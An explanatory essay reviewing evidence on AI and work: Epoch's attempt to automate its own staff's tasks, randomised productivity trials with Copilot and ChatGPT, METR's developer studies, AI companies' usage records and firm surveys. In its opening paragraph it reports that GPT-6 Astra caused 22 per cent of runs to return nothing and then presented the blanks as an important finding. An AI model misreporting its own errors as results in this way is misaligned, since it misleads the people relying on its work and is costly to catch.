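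In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65 per cent of Epoch's criteria for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is a failure, since a manager would reject or send back the work on every task. The criteria that the models met may also have been the easy ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who did not check the set-up could have believed it, so the error would have been expensive to catch.

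In November Epoch tested six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of standard benchmarks.

Epoch's result helps explain why high benchmark scores have not led to equally large savings. The formula counts work that meets 65 per cent of the criteria as a failure, just like work that meets none, and the firm pays a person in both cases. But Epoch's staff are specialists with high standards, and a test with 11 tasks at one organisation cannot represent office work in general. GDPval's second opinions suggest that many firms would accept weaker work.

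### Automating part of a task

The formula also assumes that a person starts again from scratch after a failure, which overstates the cost when the AI's draft is worth repairing. If fixing a failed attempt costs $150 instead of $400, the expected cost in the first example falls from $388 to $178 at a 16 per cent success rate. Mertens and colleagues count answers that need editing as failures of automation but still class them as useful to the worker.

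Firms can also give AI only the part of a task that it does reliably. Suppose half of the $400 task is routine, and AI does that half correctly 95 per cent of the time, at $2 an attempt and $10 for a quick check. The routine half then costs $22 on average, and a person does the rest for $200. The total of $222 is less than the cost of giving AI the whole task at a 16 per cent success rate. Similarly, Epoch now partly automates making basic charts in its daily work. It dropped that task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first try.

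Thompson observes that the move from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step. In the example, AI that succeeds 95 per cent of the time reduces the cost to $72, of which $50 is review. Perfect AI would save only another $20 unless the firm also stopped reviewing. At a 99 per cent success rate, dropping the review pays only if an undetected mistake costs less than about $5,400. A mistake in many product descriptions would cost far less than that, but one in a tax return or a building plan could cost far more. Cheaper tokens do not change this, so people are likely to keep checking tax returns and building plans for longer.

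### Work that nobody would have hired a person to do

All of these calculations compare AI with a person who would otherwise do the task, but some buyers would not hire anyone. A shop owner who would pay $60 for a flyer, but not the $400 a designer charges, goes without one. If an AI attempt costs $2, the owner spends $5 worth of time reviewing it, and one attempt in three is usable, a usable flyer costs $21 on average. Review is quick because the flyer doesn't have to meet a designer's standard and the owner bears the cost of any mistake.

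Lower costs most clearly widen the range of work that gets done in cases like this, but they add little paid work for people, since the only human work is the owner's unpaid checking. The graded samples do not show how common such cases are. GDPval takes its tasks from existing jobs, and the Remote Labor Index uses projects for which a client had already paid a freelancer, so both leave out entirely new products, as Wright's study did.

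## Experiments with workers: speed, quality and tasks outside their training

Grading output is a way to compare an AI's work with a person's, but many people who use AI at work still do the task themselves with its help. Comparing users with non-users is a poor way to measure how much the AI helps, because the keenest users may already have been faster. Researchers therefore assign the tool at random. In large enough groups, differences in skill and motivation roughly cancel out, so any remaining gap in performance can be attributed to the tool.

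People who are offered a tool don't always use it. In September 2022 Microsoft offered GitHub Copilot, a program that suggests code as a programmer types, to about half of 1,746 developers, and only 8.5 per cent of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Suppose a group with access to a tool finishes 10 per cent more tasks than a group without, but only 40 per cent of its members use the tool. If the offer changed nothing for the others, the tool raised its users' output by 25 per cent. Researchers often report this effect on users, but an employer who only offers the tool would get the smaller gain measured across the whole group.

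Some companies give all their workers the tool, but on different dates. Researchers can then compare those who have it with those still waiting, much as Lawrence can be compared with Lowell in the telephone study. The evidence is weaker if the company chose the order for its own reasons.

### The first results

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server, and gave 45 of them Copilot. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. That is 56 per cent less time, though with so few people the true saving could be from 21 to 89 per cent. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

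Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations. The half who could use ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time. Their work was also 18 per cent better, and the gap between workers narrowed, according to the published abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

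Gains in everyday work were smaller. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of Copilot at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more pull requests (pieces of code submitted for colleagues to review) a week, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Only Microsoft's result was clearly above zero by itself. Accenture abandoned a further trial after laying off 42 per cent of the participants, and including it lowers the estimate to 21 per cent. Code quality does not seem to have fallen at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile code succeeded. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), another randomised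 trial in a company, found that developers with AI were about 21 per cent faster.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of office work with AI, followed 5,172 customer support workers as they got an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, the workers resolved 15 per cent more customer issues an hour.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested how much the benefit of AI depends on the task. They studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using the 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from product ideas to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and scored between 5.7 and 5.9 out of 10 for quality, compared with 4.4 for those without it.

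The other consultants had to solve a business problem from company data and interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the problem to look about as hard as the shoe project, but to be one that GPT-4 would get wrong without human guidance. Some consultants also got a briefing on how to write instructions for the AI. The last column shows the average time divided by the share of correct answers.

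| Consultants | Correct answers | Average time | Coherence score | Time per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 | 45 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 | 44 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and a briefing | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 | 44 minutes |

GPT-4 saved workers up to 12 minutes per attempt but almost no time per correct answer. Answers produced with it read better but were wrong more often, so a manager would probably have found the mistakes harder to spot. The briefing didn't protect workers from these mistakes, though the difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance.

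### Who gained most

In most of these trials, the weaker or newer workers gained the most. In an earlier version of the customer support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34 per cent and experienced ones by very little. In the final version, the best workers got slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. At Microsoft, developers who had joined recently raised their output by 27 to 39 per cent, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8 to 13 per cent, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two groups' gains differed. Among the consultants on the shoe project, the half who had done worse on a preliminary task improved more, but the other half improved too.

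Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI passes on the habits of the best workers to the others. This explanation fits customer support, where a good reply to a common complaint can be reused. It may not apply to work where the hard part is judging the AI's advice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small businesses in Kenya, in which successful owners profited from AI advice and struggling ones did worse after following it.

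A narrower gap between novices and experts could also lower pay. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, if a tool does the expert part of a job, more people can do the job and its pay tends to fall. These trials were too short to show whether that happened.

### Programmers who were slower and didn't notice

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, doubted the early results for programmers. A simple web server probably resembles much of the models' training code, and programmers can submit more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Their trial, for METR, used real tasks from large public software projects. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks in advance, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each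 one, so the same person worked both with and without it.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. In fact, the tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Economists who forecast the result predicted a time saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well, which fits the other trials, since an expert has less to gain from a tool's knowledge. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code,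 where AI might save a lot of time.

The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. The freelancers in the 2022 trial, by contrast, underestimated their gain from Copilot, putting it at 35 per cent when it was 56 per cent. Self-reported time savings are therefore weak evidence. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they had the 2025 result in mind.

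AI estimates of the savings are not obviously better. METR (2026) had a language model judge how long 5,305 sessions of coding with Claude would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for seven staff members ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but the researcher considered this a soft upper limit and thought the true gain was substantially lower. This is another reason to discount Anthropic's similar estimate of 9 to 12 times.

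### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools, including agents, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table compares it with the earlier trials. Cui and colleagues found that developers completed 26 per cent more tasks a week, which the table converts into time per task. A minus sign means AI saved time.

| Trial | Work | Change in time per task | Margin of error |
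| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | One simple web server, 2022 | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| Cui and colleagues | Everyday work at three companies, 2022–23 | −21% | −32% to −6% |
| Becker and colleagues | Familiar open-source projects, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR (2026), returning developers | Open-source projects, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, new developers | Open-source projects, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

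METR considers its new figures unreliable and probably too low. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

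A few missing tasks like that can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent, and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. Including the ninth task raises the overall saving from 10 per cent to 54 per cent, as the total falls from 36 hours to 16.4. However, the 20 hours is the developer's own estimate, and developers' estimates in 2025 were poor.

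In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the missing tasks would have raised the average saving, but not necessarily by much. The first trial may have had the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk doing important or daunting tasks without AI. AI probably speeds up experienced programmers in 2026, and METR agrees, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

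### Agents and office software

There is less evidence on agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents raised productivity but harmed understanding, which matters if the same people later have to check or repair the code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some randomised trials of AI in developers' normal work found no significant change in the number of pull requests, while others found a significant rise.

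Nearly all trials compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't show what a better model adds. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined that question and found no gain in completed work from higher-scoring models. One possible reason is that finished code has to wait for a colleague's review, so writing it faster or better doesn't get more of it released.

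The largest trial of office software had a similarly modest result. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes how Microsoft and 66 large companies gave a random half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds AI into email, documents and meetings. The researchers tracked workers' software use for six months instead of asking them how much time they saved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that workers with access created modestly more Word documents and read more of their colleagues' documents. They used the tool most often to summarise meetings, but spent about as long in meetings as before.

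The researchers suggest that AI summaries made meetings more useful, so people moved more work into them. If so, the workers responded much as Bessen's cloth buyers did. But employers pay for the time spent in meetings, and the software records don't show whether the extra meetings and documents were worth having. Some of the workers without Copilot may also have used ChatGPT, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

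### Doing another occupation's work

The trials described so far mostly gave people tasks in their own line of work. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether AI lets people do a specialist's work. In spring 2024, BCG consultants attempted data science problems. A random half used ChatGPT, and the rest used ordinary websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. More than 60 per cent of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. The researchers assigned each consultant two of three 90-minute tasks, and 487 finished both. They designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would fail them on its own.

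For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants scored below them.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | With ChatGPT, consultants who could already code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning and merging data in Python | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistical reasoning | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Predicting football results | 43 | 26 | 20 |

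ChatGPT closed most of the gap in coding, where the instructions gave detailed guidance on the steps. It helped much less with prediction, where consultants had to choose their own method. The comparison also favors the consultants, because a company choosing whom to assign would compare them with data scientists who have ChatGPT too. The tasks were short, whereas a whole project can include working out what to predict and whether the data are good enough.

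The consultants did not keep this ability without ChatGPT. When everybody later answered five technical questions without it, those who had used it did no better than the others. They had also become more overconfident in it, rating its chances on four problems that it could not solve 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. In its own account, BCG gives "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether AI can expand what employees can do. Wiles and colleagues conclude more cautiously that consultants with AI are not interchangeable with data scientists.

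A single session is a poor test of learning, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that support staff did learn from their assistant in daily use. Few consultants will have to work without AI, so the more serious problem is that someone who has learned no statistics can't tell when ChatGPT's statistics are wrong. A skill that depends entirely on the tool is also unlikely to raise anyone's pay for long, since any colleague can use the same tool.

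Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) found in *The GenAI Wall Effect* that the benefit of AI depends on how far people move from their usual work. Staff at IG, a British financial technology company, planned and wrote articles for its website. Web analysts usually wrote these articles, but the study also included marketing specialists, data scientists and software developers (Fortune, 2026). With AI, the marketers developed ideas nearly as well as the web analysts (Business Report, *The 'AI wall' is real, and it's limiting what workers can do*). Expertise mattered more in the writing, and the technology staff gained least. The study had only 12 web analysts and 26 marketers (*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*), so the result needs to be replicated.

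The BCG consultants did better in an unfamiliar field than IG's technology staff. One reason may be that data science was closer to their training, since economics, finance and engineering were the most common degrees among consultants in the firm's 2023 trial. Code also gives quick feedback, because a program that doesn't run is obviously wrong, whereas a dull article looks finished. In the production model used to interpret Wright's factories, AI broadens jobs if it mainly helps people with tasks far from their core skill, but so far it seems to help most with tasks close to that skill.

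These trials support the claim that AI widens the range of work one person can do, but they don't show that it adds to the total amount of paid work. The same is true of the designer who codes a website. Because the researchers assigned the tasks, only company records can show how often employees take on such work by choice.

### From time saved to costs and jobs

Speeding up one task, like making mammogram readings cheaper, may barely lower the cost of the finished product. Suppose a programmer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI halves that time. This saves 5 hours, or 12.5 per cent of the week. If colleagues then need 3 more hours to review the code, the net saving is 2 hours, or 5 per cent, before the cost of the AI. The company still pays the same salaries, so each feature gets cheaper only if the programmer uses the saved hours to produce something else of value.

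The effect on jobs depends on company decisions that these trials can't measure. If developers finish 26 per cent more tasks, a company could keep them all and produce more software, or produce the same amount with 21 per cent fewer people. In a trial that lasts a few months, the company usually doesn't change its staff or prices. Even if it later grew, it might do so by taking customers from its rivals, as French firms with robots did.

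The other difficulty is that most of the large trials tested tools from 2022 to 2024, when Copilot completed lines of code and GPT-4 was the best model. Agents can now do whole programming tasks, and current models would probably solve some of the problems that defeated GPT-4. But newer tools are harder to test because fewer people will give them up. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early, in April 2023, because developers without access were asking for it, and three years later METR found people unwilling to go without AI for even half their tasks. METR is now considering shorter trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people from keeping particular tasks out of the trial but would probably put off even more AI enthusiasts.

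## Deployed systems: usage records, company accounts and surveys of firms

AI companies' usage records, accounts of firms that use AI, and surveys of managers cover choices that trials leave out. Most of the figures come from people or companies that benefit if AI looks useful. The few from sources without such a stake tend to be less dramatic.

### Handing over a task or working alongside the model

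Anthropic regularly publishes an Economic Index, for which it uses Claude to classify samples of conversations. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, such as "translate this document", with little further input, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work through the task together. According to PPC Land, 53 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai were augmentation in February 2026, up from 52 per cent in November 2025.

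Companies can also connect their own software to Claude, often with nobody reading each answer. In an earlier edition, Anthropic classed 77 per cent of this business use as automation, against about 50 per cent on Claude.ai. PPC Land reports that the business share had fallen sharply by February because workflows were classified differently, but Anthropic (2026) describes the matching rise in augmentation as slight. The business figure is therefore not reliable evidence of a trend.

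Anthropic's index uses "automation" to describe how a person uses Claude, not whether a machine has taken over work that somebody used to do. When a shopkeeper asks Claude to translate a supplier's letter, the index counts it as automation, even if the shopkeeper would otherwise have left the letter unread. A copywriter who goes back and forth with Claude and finishes twice as many advertisements is an example of augmentation, even if the agency then lets another copywriter go.

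The split also depends on the product. For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, than in chats. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people handed over more of the work on the same kind of task. People writing a blog post typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude in a chat, but wrote a single instruction in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when both products used the same model, Sonnet. A stable split on Claude.ai can therefore hide a large shift towards handing work over as people move from chats to agents.

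The June edition also reports token use, which affects costs. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. For the best-paid third, users wrote 1.53 times as many messages and Claude's replies were 1.34 times as long. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI augments the most valuable work, because people stay involved in it. That is a reasonable reading of the chats, but the figures leave out firms' own software, which may have fully automated some valuable tasks.

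### Who is missing from usage records

Usage records cover only people who use the product. Anthropic linked its records to a survey of about 9,700 users, who are an even narrower group. It drew a random sample of users, received answers only from those who chose to reply, and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks. Computer and mathematical occupations make up about 30 per cent of the respondents but 4 per cent of American jobs. Only 12 per cent of the respondents are women, and few are drivers, cooks or builders.

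Among these keen users, 86 per cent said that AI made them faster and 82 per cent that it widened the scope of their work. Twenty-seven per cent said it saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. The last figure is the clearest sign in the survey that some of the added work is work other people would have been paid to do. For example, when a consultant drafts a contract with Claude instead of hiring a lawyer, the consultant takes on a new task and the lawyer may lose a client.

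More than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year, but only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own. Respondents who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects. Anthropic can't rule out that people who are already enthusiastic about AI delegate more. People who had already lost work to AI may also be less likely to have a Claude account and answer questions about it.

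### How much work agents do

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex, the company's agent, produced 64 per cent of the text that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, measured in tokens. This overstates Codex's share of the work, because agents write far more per task. If an agent used 20 times as many tokens per task as a chat, Codex would have done only about 8 per cent of the tasks.

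OpenAI also compares "frontier firms", the top tenth of customers by tokens per user, with firms in the middle. The top group used 2.6 times as many tokens per user in January and 8.3 times as many in June. Since OpenAI ranks firms by use and picks the top tenth afresh each month, these figures show that the gap in use has widened, but not that heavy users earn more. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of value, though it has an obvious interest in customers wanting to catch up.

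People outside engineering are taking up agents, often to work on code. From February to June, the number of people using Codex each week grew 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold in engineering, where adoption was already further along. In design departments, almost 60 per cent of messages to agents concerned code. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that more than a quarter of what its own business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people in every major occupational group could get code written successfully.

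Unlike in the BCG trial, nobody assigned these tasks, so people outside programming evidently take on programming when the tool is available. But OpenAI's staff have practically unlimited access to its best tools, and writing a script that works is easier than meeting the standard expected of a data scientist.

OpenAI also estimates that 70 per cent of sampled individual users asked Codex in May 2026 to do at least one task that would take a person over an hour, and 26 per cent asked for one that would take over eight hours. A language model made these estimates from the transcripts, and they include requests on which Codex failed.

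### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude for 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and that it raised their output by 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent. They also estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. This included interactive dashboards, documentation, small tools and experiments that were not worth a person's time.

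By a rough calculation, about half of the extra output is work that would not have happened without Claude. If a team used to do 100 units of work and now does 150, Claude helps with 59 per cent of the 150, or about 89 units. About 24 of those units, or 27 per cent, would not have been done otherwise. The team would eventually have done the rest of the extra 50 units anyway, or Anthropic would have hired people to do it.

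These are engineers' guesses about what they would have done without Claude, and METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed. Anthropic's count of merged pull requests per engineer per day is firmer evidence. It rose 67 per cent after the company adopted Claude Code, although pull requests are an imperfect measure of output.

More than half of the engineers said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent of their work. They handed over tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check. One security engineer called a solution from Claude "really smart in the dangerous way", because only someone experienced would have spotted the problem with it. The survey predates most of the agents that people now use.

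Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 agents were running six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose among engineers, sales staff and contract lawyers, and individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that code per engineer rose fivefold in six months.

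Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so AI did not shrink its workforce, but it changed whom the company hired. Since early 2025, juniors' share of technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent, and their share of technical staff from 21 to 14 per cent. If the technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors still doubled. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

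According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the report weeks before the company's expected stock market listing. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains if people believe its agents can replace junior engineers. However, the hiring figures come from employment records, and a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to invent a fall in junior hiring. It is less certain that AI caused the fall, because a fast-growing company that can attract almost anyone may prefer experienced people for other reasons.

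In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the report, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that senior engineers have to start as juniors. Hiring managers at Anthropic now value technical knowledge less and judgement more, so hiring fewer juniors could lead to the shortage of checkers that Catalini and colleagues predict. One company can avoid the shortage by recruiting people trained elsewhere, but this doesn't work for a whole industry.

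### What OpenAI spends on agents

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the AI use of its median researcher at more than $600 a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day for October. This fourfold rise in roughly two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

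According to the same report, in October agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed three times out of four at writing the code that serves models to users.

Whether this spending saves money depends on the cost of the researcher's time. If that time costs $200 an hour, a three-hour task costs $600, and an agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time saves an average of $276 before other costs. If checking the result takes half an hour, or $100, the tokens must cost less than $176 for there to be any saving. The median researcher, who spends $2,400 a day on tokens, would have to hand over about 14 such tasks daily to break even, and checking them would take seven hours.

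This calculation is a harsh test. OpenAI runs its own models, so it pays less than the list price, though computers used by its researchers can't serve customers at the same time. Partial successes also have some value, and a laboratory in a race may pay a great deal to get results sooner. Still, the calculation suggests that spending on this scale is hard to justify by savings on labour alone. The spending makes more sense if researchers are running experiments that nobody would have run before, and the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. But OpenAI notes that its supply of computing also grew, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

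In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can rise partly because they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

### A 200-person company

The most detailed independent account of AI use in a workplace is *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, published by Harvard Business Review in February 2026. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company of about 200 people for eight months. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anybody to use them.

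Staff took on work that others used to do. Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers did engineering tasks. Some of this work might otherwise have justified hiring someone. Engineers then had to review and correct their colleagues' half-finished code, often in response to informal requests that weren't counted in anyone's workload. People also worked during lunch and in the evening, because starting a task had become as easy as typing a sentence, and they kept several tasks going at once.

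At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, each person clearly did a wider range of work, without extra pay. The wage bill stayed the same while output rose, so each unit of output became cheaper, but partly because people worked longer for the same salary. Those unpaid evenings would appear as a productivity gain in a record of labour costs per unit. Ranganathan and Ye warn that the pace may lead to fatigue and worse decisions. The study covered one firm with no comparison group, and its staff were unusually free to choose their tasks, so the results might be quite different at a call centre or an insurer.

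### Customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became a widely cited example of AI replacing staff. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, resolved problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and would improve profits by an estimated $40 million that year.

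The sum works out to about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. That is a lot for customer service, much of which Klarna bought from outside contractors, so the estimate may include benefits other than lower staff costs. The comparison of times also favors the AI, since people tend to get the difficult chats that the assistant can't resolve. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong incentive to appear to need few employees.

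In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had led to "lower quality", and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant, and later in 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 agents, so the many accounts that call the experiment a failure go too far. The renewed hiring is better evidence about unit cost, because Klarna had counted how many chats the AI closed and how long they took, and found only later that some had not been handled well enough.

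Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a similar mistake but reversed it sooner. Switzer reports that in July 2025 the bank tried to cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. It withdrew the cuts the next month, after the union disputed that calls had fallen. Switzer also reports a much larger plan at WiseTech Global, an Australian maker of logistics software, which announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 2,000 jobs over two years. Product development and customer service teams could lose up to half their staff. WiseTech calls this an AI transformation, but investors usually prefer that explanation to one about overstaffing or weak sales, so the label deserves some suspicion until the company has done the work with fewer people.

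### More output than people can use

When production is cheap, it is easy to produce more than anyone wants or has time to look at. Hochstein describes an estimate of how long Anthropic's staff would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Marketing staff would need 12 hours, lawyers and policy staff 26, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At the assumed reading speed, 424 hours is about 8.5 million tokens, which would cost $340 to write at Fable 5.2's list price and over $21,000 to read if staff time costs $50 an hour.

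Engineers don't need to read all the code that agents write, because they can run tests and ask other agents to review it. Bot Mutiny reports that employees now spend about 22 per cent of their time managing agents, more than twice as much as a year earlier. They write specifications, build tools to monitor the agents and sort urgent requests from trivial ones. One engineer compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm over a juice box that needs opening as over a bleeding finger. A count of job titles would miss this new work.

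Outside companies, music offers the clearest test of whether people want the extra output. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October, more than half of all uploads on its busiest days. These tracks drew only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, typically from bots that play tracks to collect royalties. If the fraud rate were still that high, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks would account for well under 1 per cent of all streams.

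The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI because listeners spend most of their time on older music, so new tracks by people also get few plays. A fair test would compare new AI tracks with new human ones. Deezer also labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations, which reduces how much people hear it. The company presents itself as the service that filters AI music. Even so, production has grown enormously and listening has not. AI made recording a song much cheaper but did not give listeners more time. In Bessen's terms, the price of a song was already close to zero for subscribers, so a price cut could bring in few new buyers.

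Software may turn out differently, because a program can be useful to one person even if nobody else wants it. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. That shows how widely agents have spread, but not how many of the projects would have existed without them or have any users. In the survey behind Anthropic's 27 per cent figure, engineers said they would not have built those dashboards and tools by hand, but they were not asked whether anyone had felt the need for them before.

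### Surveys of firms

Surveys reach companies that publish nothing about themselves, but they disagree even on how many use AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Share of firms using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Census Bureau, late 2025 to early 2026 | A representative sample of American businesses | About 18% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published 2026 | Almost 6,000 executives in four countries | About 70% |
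| McKinsey, 2025 | Almost 2,000 people in 105 countries | 88% |

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey counts every business equally, and most American businesses are tiny. Weighted by employment, the share using AI is about 32 per cent. In late 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. The reported share, previously about 10 per cent, jumped as a result, so a chart that joins the old and new figures exaggerates how fast AI is spreading. McKinsey's respondents come mostly from larger companies, and its survey counts a company as using AI if one department does. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the results that the Census Bureau does not.

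Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms. More than 80 per cent reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. Employees in a parallel survey expected a 0.5 per cent rise in employment.

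The executives forecast that AI will lower the labour needed per unit by 1.4 per cent and raise sales by only 0.8 per cent. In Bessen's model, if firms pass on the whole saving, this implies a price elasticity of about 0.6, below the level of 1 at which jobs hold steady. If firms pass on less, the elasticity could be higher and jobs would still fall. The forecasts are guesses, since most of the executives had not yet seen any effect, and they used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The forecast gains are also much smaller than those AI companies report for their own staff.

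McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025) forecasts larger changes. About a third of its respondents expected AI to reduce their company's workforce by at least 3 per cent within a year, and 13 per cent expected an increase of that size. But only 39 per cent reported any effect of AI on their company's profits so far, and most of those put it at less than 5 per cent.

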